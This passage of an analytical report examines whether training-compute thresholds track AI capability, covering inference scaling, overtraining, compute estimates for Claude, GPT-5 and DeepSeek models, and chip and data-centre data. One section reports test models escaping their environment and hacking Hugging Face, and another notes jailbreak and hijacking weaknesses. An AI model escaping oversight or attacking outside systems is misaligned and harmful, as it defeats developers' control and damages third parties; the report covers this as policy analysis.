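He concludes that a model below a threshold could perform like one well above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference. By the rule of thumb, it gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, which puts it close to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

Using that much inference on every request would be extremely expensive, but Ord's concern applies even if people do it only occasionally. In an appendix, he considers a model with 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. By his rough arithmetic, answering questions uses more compute than training only after about 10 billion answers. Someone with a single important question could have the model write trillions of tokens before the compute used became noticeable next to that of training. A user with a few important tasks might therefore scale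 inference by a factor of 100,000 on those alone.

Ord also concedes that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, and that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Getting past these plateaus takes substantial research, though he points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. He adds that inference helps most where somebody can check the answer, or where people would need a long time to work it out.

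In the February version, Ord wrote that inference scaling could break the strategy of governing AI by compute thresholds. In the October version, he wrote only that it complicated the strategy. He added that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference scaling, and that the most capable models will probably still be among them. This largely answers the original worry for a regulator who wants to know which models are at the frontier, but not for one who wants a threshold to mark a fixed level of ability, because a model below the threshold could still reach that level with enough inference.

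### Ord's argument about inference inside training

Developers can also use inference to improve the next model. A reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, software checks them, and the developer trains on the best ones. Ord thinks this would mainly let pretraining grow again by supplying more good data.

He thinks the consequences would be larger if developers repeated the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead and play better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search found. The improved network made the search stronger, so the search found better moves for the network to learn from. After 40 days, the system had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, when the best human players were in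 the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

To carry over to language models, the argument also requires that extra inference reliably produce better answers and that the next model learn to match them without the extra inference. Ord says it is not at all clear that this will work. The process might stall quickly, need a larger model each time, take too long per round, or work only in fields such as maths and coding, where software can check results. In October he added that nobody had yet seen a developer make it work for language models, which "should give pause".

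If it did work, the compute total would include its compute because, as Ord notes, inference used during training counts towards the European threshold and would help push a model over that threshold. The total would still be a poor guide to capability, because each FLOP in such a process might add much more capability than a FLOP of ordinary pretraining, or much less once the process had stalled.

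Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious part of Ord's argument because smaller models and falling prices make such a loop cheaper to run. However, he had no direct evidence that developers were running one.

### How much inference replaces training

The deployment argument depends on how much inference it takes to make up for less training, and on how much training inference can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) made early estimates for Epoch AI in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which examined five techniques, including repeated sampling, step-by-step reasoning and searching ahead in board games.

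| Kind of task | Extra inference, in orders of magnitude | Training saved, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or skills | 1–2 | About 1 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that divide into easier parts | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

The trade-off in the last row had been observed only in coding and formal mathematics. The combined gain from several techniques was usually smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Overtraining, one of the five techniques, was used in the opposite direction and could cut inference compute by a factor of about 5 with about 16 times more training compute. The refit constants give a similar increase in training compute, a factor of 14, for a model a fifth of the optimal size.

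They also predicted that companies would offer the public cheap versions of their models, while more capable versions that used more inference would exist but not be available at scale. Neither the compute total nor tests of the public version would then show the highest capability a developer could get from its model.

Ruiloba Portilla repeated the exercise in August 2026 with reasoning models. He grouped test runs by the model's training compute and the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He then compared how many tokens models at different levels of training compute needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. But these figures differ by a factor of 14.4, or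 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of about 25. On a test of reasoning over long documents, he found a difference of about one order of magnitude.

Counting tokens probably makes inference look like a worse substitute for training compute than it is. A compute-optimal model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so it takes about a third as much compute to generate each token. If the models in the GPQA comparison differed in this way, 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure of compute. His groups are small, and his training figures for closed models are estimates. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so some of the difference may come from better methods.

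These rates are close to Ord's rule of thumb. If replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of inference compute, then one order of inference replaces 0.71 orders of training. At 1.16, it replaces 0.86. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla differ on how far the exchange extends. Ord's example needs it to hold over four orders of magnitude, but Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every release period he examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On most of his tests, however, newer models could use more tokens before their scores peaked. His data cover single runs and leave out repeated sampling, which had the widest range in the 2023 estimates.

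### Why the rate depends on the task

OpenAI's two open models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company released them on the same day and each has several settings for how long it reasons. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget.

The benefit of longer reasoning varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can use software tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally benefited more on harder benchmarks. Each gain is estimated from only two settings, so the individual ratios are rough.

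The smaller model also saves little inference compute. It uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and the larger one uses 5.1 billion, so it can generate only 1.4 times as many tokens with the same compute. At the rates above, that is far too few to offset a ninefold difference in training compute.

*When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) compared four of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on a difficult packing puzzle, letting each use up to 50 million tokens. The largest led at every budget. After 500,000 tokens it was already 525 Elo points ahead of the 27-billion-parameter model, enough to win about 95% of comparisons. The largest model uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so it also needed fewer operations per token than the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller models' results varied more between trials, so they depended more on making several attempts and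 keeping the best. The comparison covers one puzzle, with five trials per model.

Evidence conflicts on whether larger models need fewer tokens for the same problem. Ruiloba Portilla thinks that more training compute makes models more token-efficient. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five sizes of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each on more than 4,000 problems. Larger models solved harder problems, but there was little sign that they used fewer tokens. Their shared teacher may have given them similar reasoning patterns. If the result holds more widely, a small model needs less compute, in proportion to its size, on every problem it can solve, and extra inference won't help it solve the hardest problems.

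The exchange rate also allows a rough comparison between the direct and indirect effects of overtraining. Under the refit constants, the compute used to train Llama 3 8B would have produced a compute-optimal model with about 81 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model can generate ten times as many tokens as that model with the same inference compute. At the rates above, the extra tokens are equivalent to five to seven times more training compute, which about cancels the factor of 5.5 lost to overtraining. The original constants give a gain of 3.4 to 4.4 and a loss of 2.5, so total training compute would slightly understate what the overtrained model could do. Only the rough size of these numbers is meaningful, because Llama 3 8B isn't a reasoning model and the rates come from other models on a science test. The numbers also assume that the smaller model has not reached its plateau.

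### Scaling laws that include inference or reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2026 fitted pretraining and a later stage together, and they reached conflicting conclusions about overtraining. Under the law from Roberts and colleagues, small, heavily overtrained models do best when every model has the same inference budget. They fitted the law to 85 models near the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, then trained 21 overtrained models to test it. The version based on loss predicted the overtrained models' results with an average error of 2.8%, and the version based on accuracy with an error of 8.4%. Both versions somewhat overestimated how well these models would perform.

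Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, though on some tasks every model nearly always failed. On a set of easy science questions, overtrained models succeeded 0.14% of the time and Chinchilla-style models 0.07%. After fine-tuning, the law's optimum involved somewhat less overtraining but still exceeded the Chinchilla ratio, and the best overtrained models kept their lead. On SciQ, another set of science questions, a fine-tuned overtrained model with 149 million parameters solved 56%, and the best Chinchilla-style model, with 901 million, solved 29%. This partly answers the worry that overtrained models lose too much in fine-tuning, at least for models under a billion parameters.

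Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning instead, using chess because software can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

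R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / 10^20)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the loss after pretraining and C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives R at 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g gives the gain in R from each further tenfold increase in C_RL. A lower pretraining loss strongly predicted a higher R after reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster.

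Shen and colleagues then used the law to find the best way to divide a fixed training budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The best number of pretraining tokens per parameter stayed close to the Chinchilla ratio, so overtraining was not the best use of the budget under this law.

The two results differ because the studies set different compute budgets. Roberts and colleagues give the small model many more attempts after training and leave the compute for those attempts out of its training total. Shen and colleagues count the text generated during reinforcement learning as part of the training budget and then score a single attempt. Sampling from their smaller chess models took less compute, but that alone did not make overtraining worthwhile. Overtraining is worthwhile only if the budget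 also includes use after release.

They also found some overlap between the gains from reinforcement learning and repeated sampling. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on one attempt, but in all but the smallest model it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Much of its benefit was to make the model more likely to give an answer on the first attempt that it could already have found by trying repeatedly. Multiplying a tenfold gain from reasoning training by a separate gain from repeated attempts would therefore count some improvement twice.

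Shen and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement. The last checkpoint was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, which is ten times the usual ratio but well below the 2,000 or more at which OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether models pretrained that long also become harder to improve with reinforcement learning.

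## Cases in which compute totals and capability came apart

In three well-known cases, developers built leading models with much less training compute than outsiders expected. Better methods and post-training explain most of the difference. Overtraining raises the compute needed for a given capability, so it does not explain the difference. In a fourth case, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems, and California's frontier AI law did not apply. The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident is enough to explain why, though some people blame its compute threshold.

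All four cases became known because they surprised people. A model that performs about as well as its compute total suggests doesn't make news, so these cases can't show how common exceptions are. Data on released models give a better estimate. By the rough calculation from the study by Mertens and colleagues, a model trained with ten times the compute of another by the same developer, from the same period, would still score lower about 13% of the time. Hundreds of models will therefore include some striking exceptions even if compute is a useful guide.

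A single case can show that a gap of a certain size between training compute and capability is possible. It can also show the cause if the developer has published enough about the model, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less, so the figures for their models come from outside estimates or brief statements by people with a stake in regulation.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability, and that some had used well below that amount. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he thought outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and he credited much of the recent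 progress to better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the figure the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP while arguing against a lower legal threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Applying his figure to the Claude models McCandlish meant would have overestimated their compute at least tenfold.

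Both men could be right, because Sacks may have had other companies' models in mind. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source for the figure. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips reached 15–35% of that speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, the run used about 3 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is somewhat below Sacks's figure but several times McCandlish's.

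Infobae also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat Astra on four benchmarks, including tests of coding and formal mathematics. If Fable 5.1 is one of the models that used less than 10^26 FLOP, ranking the two by compute would give the wrong order for those tests. McCandlish named no models, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable 5.1 is one of them.

McCandlish also didn't explain how Anthropic counts compute. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and the same amount again for reinforcement learning, the proportion reported for Grok 4. Counting only pretraining would put it below 10^26 FLOP, while California's method, which includes reinforcement learning, would put it at 1.2 × 10^26. McCandlish was discussing the Californian threshold, so he may have used the state's method, but his reported statement isn't enough to confirm this.

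"Most models" may also refer to only a few separate training runs. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, the blogger sshh tested models on dated events to find when their knowledge ended. For every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards, it seemed to end in late December 2025, which sshh took as a sign that they came from one pretraining run. That is speculative, since different runs could use data with the same end date. If sshh is right, several releases below 10^26 FLOP count as only one piece of evidence about pretraining.

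Some outside evidence supports the claim that people had overestimated training compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It labelled the estimate speculative and based it mainly on the model's likely size relative to earlier ones. Its May 2026 count listed no Claude model above 10^26 FLOP.

Overtraining can't explain how a model with a tenth of the compute could compete with the leaders. If the Claude models were trained at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and a rival's model at the optimal ratio, the refit constants imply that Anthropic's other advantages had to make up for a compute gap of about 16-fold instead of 10-fold. That is large, but well within the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers' models.

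McCandlish's explanation is therefore plausible, though "algorithms" could cover several things. Kaplan's figures for older models suggest that reinforcement learning is one of them. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sparser models, better data and text generated by other models may also have contributed. Anthropic has an interest in the figure because it makes the company look unusually efficient and supports its case for a lower threshold. But McCandlish acknowledged that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that publishing the figure gave competitors useful information.

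### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but its final training run probably used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An observer who saw only the compute totals would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model. Earlier whole-number versions of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the AI news site Transformer, so an observer relying on the pattern would have expected a far larger training run.

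Neither model has a reliable public figure for training compute. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but its count from May 2026 puts the model above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. For the earlier estimate, Epoch AI fitted curves relating compute to benchmark scores for models with known compute, then read off the compute that would match GPT-4.5's scores. In tests on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

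Estimates of this kind can't show that compute and capability diverged, because they are based on the assumption that the two go together. The same list put GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP partly because it performed better than GPT-4.5. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is more useful because Epoch AI based it on OpenAI's spending, timetable and choice of training methods, though it is still an inference.

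Epoch AI's explanation relies on the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning methods. Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so developers could save a lot of compute by cutting pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gets the same overall result with only $20 million of pretraining, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

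OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because post-training a larger model takes more time, more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and competitors were catching up. Chips were also scarce. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

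Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller model to make inference cheaper, but can't tell how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. Overtraining a small model would have made GPT-5's compute total larger for the same capability, so the aim of cheaper inference doesn't explain why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute.

OpenAI later published data that help to separate pretraining from post-training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the pretraining loss of the company's models on its own internal code. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's capability index, as IT之家 reports:

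| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while pretraining loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, as expected from its greater pretraining compute, but it ranked below both reasoning models in capability. Post-training and longer reasoning therefore made the capability ranking differ from the ranking by pretraining loss.

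GPT-5 probably fits this pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except that GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than other models of its time, close to that of GPT-5.5. GPT-5 came before GPT-5.2, so its base model was probably worse at predicting text than GPT-4.5's.

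The loss data have weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons of the two. The test set is small, and thezvi mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Loss on code may also be a poor guide to other abilities.

The blogger tmychow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as the scaling trend predicted for ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. The combined benchmark scale from Ho and colleagues supports this, since GPT-4.5's lead over the original GPT-4 was slightly larger than the gain from ten times the compute within the Llama families. Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that larger pretraining runs no longer helped, but it looked disappointing because reasoning models had gained more by means other than larger pretraining runs.

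Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary. Post-training started as a tiny share of total compute, so developers could increase it quickly at first, but not for much longer than a year. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the hardware reported for GPT-6 Astra suggests it did. Pretraining loss also began falling again with GPT-5.3, and Pachocki says OpenAI has since reduced it to below 0.8. He attributes the faster improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute. McCandlish's account has a different emphasis, and the two companies may have taken different approaches.

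GPT-5 departed from the usual link between compute and capability only in its final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Regulators don't usually count failed experiments and exploratory research, so a legal compute total would not include this increase.

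### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning and other post-training bring R1's total training compute to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, are both well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

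DeepSeek's V3 became the strongest open model of its time with about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so an observer who compared the totals would have expected V3 to be clearly weaker. R1 then came close to the best AIME result in OpenAI's chart for o1. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which was probably the basis for o1, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

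DeepSeek's earlier models were already unusually efficient. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, it got an estimate of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which had used only 1.0 × 10^24. For the largest Llama model, the estimate was about a third too low. Someone using scores to identify which developers had access to a lot of compute would have overestimated DeepSeek's compute and underestimated Meta's.

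DeepSeek published its methods, so the causes are clearer than for Claude or GPT-5. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, so it can store a lot of knowledge while using few parameters per token. Epoch AI also points to a more compact way of storing earlier parts of a text, and to training the model to predict more than one token ahead. R1's reinforcement learning then added much more capability than its share of compute would suggest.

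V3 is also more overtrained than Llama 3.1 405B. It was trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 39 for the Llama model. If V3 were a dense model with 37 billion parameters, the refit constants imply that overtraining would have raised its compute by a factor of about 2.3, compared with only about 1.1 for the Llama model. The real penalty for V3 is probably smaller, because sparse models seem to have a higher optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters. Either way, DeepSeek's methods had to make up for overtraining as well as a tenfold difference in compute.

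The best-known figures for these models are costs, and they leave out a lot. DeepSeek put V3 at about $5.6 million, the rental price of the chips for the official training run, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Its later figure of $294,000 for R1's reasoning training excluded the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

These omissions matter less when comparing compute totals. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B also covers only the final model, so it can fairly be compared with V3's, which is about a tenth as large. The omissions matter more when estimating how much compute a company needs to become a developer like DeepSeek. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference, according to Epoch AI. A company with only enough chips for one run the size of V3's would probably struggle to discover the methods that made that run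 efficient.

DeepSeek also shows that models trained with less compute can still be risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the company's latest models would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and to jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those weaknesses depend on safety training and safeguards, which a compute total doesn't measure.

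### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53.

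According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law because the law relied solely on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This would require the two models to have used less compute than that. He may have good grounds for the claim, but OpenAI has published no compute figure to check it against. McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data.

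SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition of these is an obstacle regardless of the models' compute. Losing control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

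The incident involved the kinds of conduct that worried lawmakers. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near the scale the definition requires. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here most naturally means the criteria for reporting an incident rather than 10^26 FLOP.

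An incident must meet both requirements to be reportable, because the law's definitions of these incidents refer to frontier models. If the two models were above 10^26 FLOP, the incident was unreportable only because of how the law defines an incident. If they were below it, the incident met neither requirement, and a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable.

OpenAI's response fits this reading. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted these incidents to include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request concerned when the law applies and what counts as an incident, with no mention of a lower compute threshold.

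The state's own proposals also focus on incidents and testing. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations developed with four outside experts. According to CalMatters, the recommendations include wider incident reporting and a shorter deadline for critical incidents, 48 hours instead of 15 days. The governor also wants independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Neither article mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold.

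One recommendation does cover compute. It would require developers to disclose how much they use to automate AI development, rather than the total used to train a model. Separately, starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the law's definitions, including its training-compute threshold, need updating.

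## What chip, data centre and power data can reveal

The main advantage of data on chips, data centres and electricity is that they are available early. They show roughly how much training is possible, but they are a poor guide to the size of any one training run and a worse guide to what the resulting model can do.

### From chips sold to a model's capability

An outsider who starts with chip market data has to estimate, in turn, how many chips companies have sold, how many are running, how many one developer uses, how much work those chips do in a final training run, and how capable the resulting model is. Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The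 last row uses the study by Mertens and colleagues.

| Step | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to chips running | 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, of which 12–16 million were running | Installation may take one quarter or two |
| Chips running to one developer's capacity | OpenAI 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million | 90% intervals of 1.3–2.2 million and 1.0–2.5 million |
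| Capacity to final training runs | Roughly 10–23% of research compute spending at three companies | Most developers don't publish the split |
| Chip time to FLOP | 15–35% of top speed in pretraining | A factor of 2.3 |
| FLOP to capability | Depends on data, methods and post-training | A 41-fold spread in efficiency among major developers' models |

The largest uncertainty is in the last row, and better hardware data can't reduce it.

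Chip sales figures are estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing their revenue by estimated prices. For Amazon, it assumes that two large data centres with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips hold about half of all those deployed. Amazon's sales figure therefore isn't an independent check on data-centre estimates. For Huawei, it combines analysts' figures, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.

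The company that owns a chip is also not always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for cloud customers or for recommending content and advertisements. OpenAI is the easiest to track because it has disclosed its data-centre power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so growth in the total is only weak evidence about frontier models.

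### How fast capacity is growing

The compute of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. The estimate uses sales data of the kind just described and weights each type of chip by its top speed. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

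Epoch AI estimated in November that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales data with an index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It implies that each unit of 8-bit compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates the growth in what developers can deploy.

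Which operating data centre is the largest depends on whether size is measured by power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power, at about 946 megawatts, but more computing capacity.

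Most of the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they count cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate each unit's capacity from product specifications, and calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing hardware alone can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also estimates that its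 database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Power is only a rough guide to compute because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia whose 170 megawatts support about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 supports about 1,180 per megawatt, so comparing the two sites by power alone would overstate Horinger's relative compute by a factor of about 2.5.

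### The largest run one site could support

Colossus 2 is a good example because its owner has published chip counts. SpaceX's filing for its share sale lists two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia chips and one of at least 220,000. The servers containing these chips use about 830 megawatts. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts, the figure in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Separate calculations give about 850 megawatts based on the site's cooling and about 900 megawatts based on its power supply.

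The 440,000 chips have a combined top speed of 2.20 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. Suppose a developer used all of them for 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, and they ran at a quarter of top speed:

(2.20 × 10^21) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.25 ≈ 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining, which would give 2.9 × 10^27 to 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP for this site. They chose that range for Nvidia H800s, which have slower connections between chips, so the range may be too low here. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would halve the FLOP estimate.

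This is about six to thirteen times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run according to Epoch AI. At a quarter of its top speed, the site would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in five hours and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The capacity of such a site can't show whether a particular model is above or below either threshold.

Actual training runs there are probably much smaller, because Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Cursor share the site. If one of them trained on a third of the chips for 60 days, the run would use about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the figure for the whole site.

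OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which supports the same conclusion. If those chips are as fast as the ones in Colossus 2, 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s. That is about 15% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it had when it trained the model.

Even an exact total for training compute would not show how overtrained the model was. This matters because, under the refit constants, a model one-fifth of the compute-optimal size needs 14 times as much training compute to reach the same loss.

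### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs take up a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu compared three companies:

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

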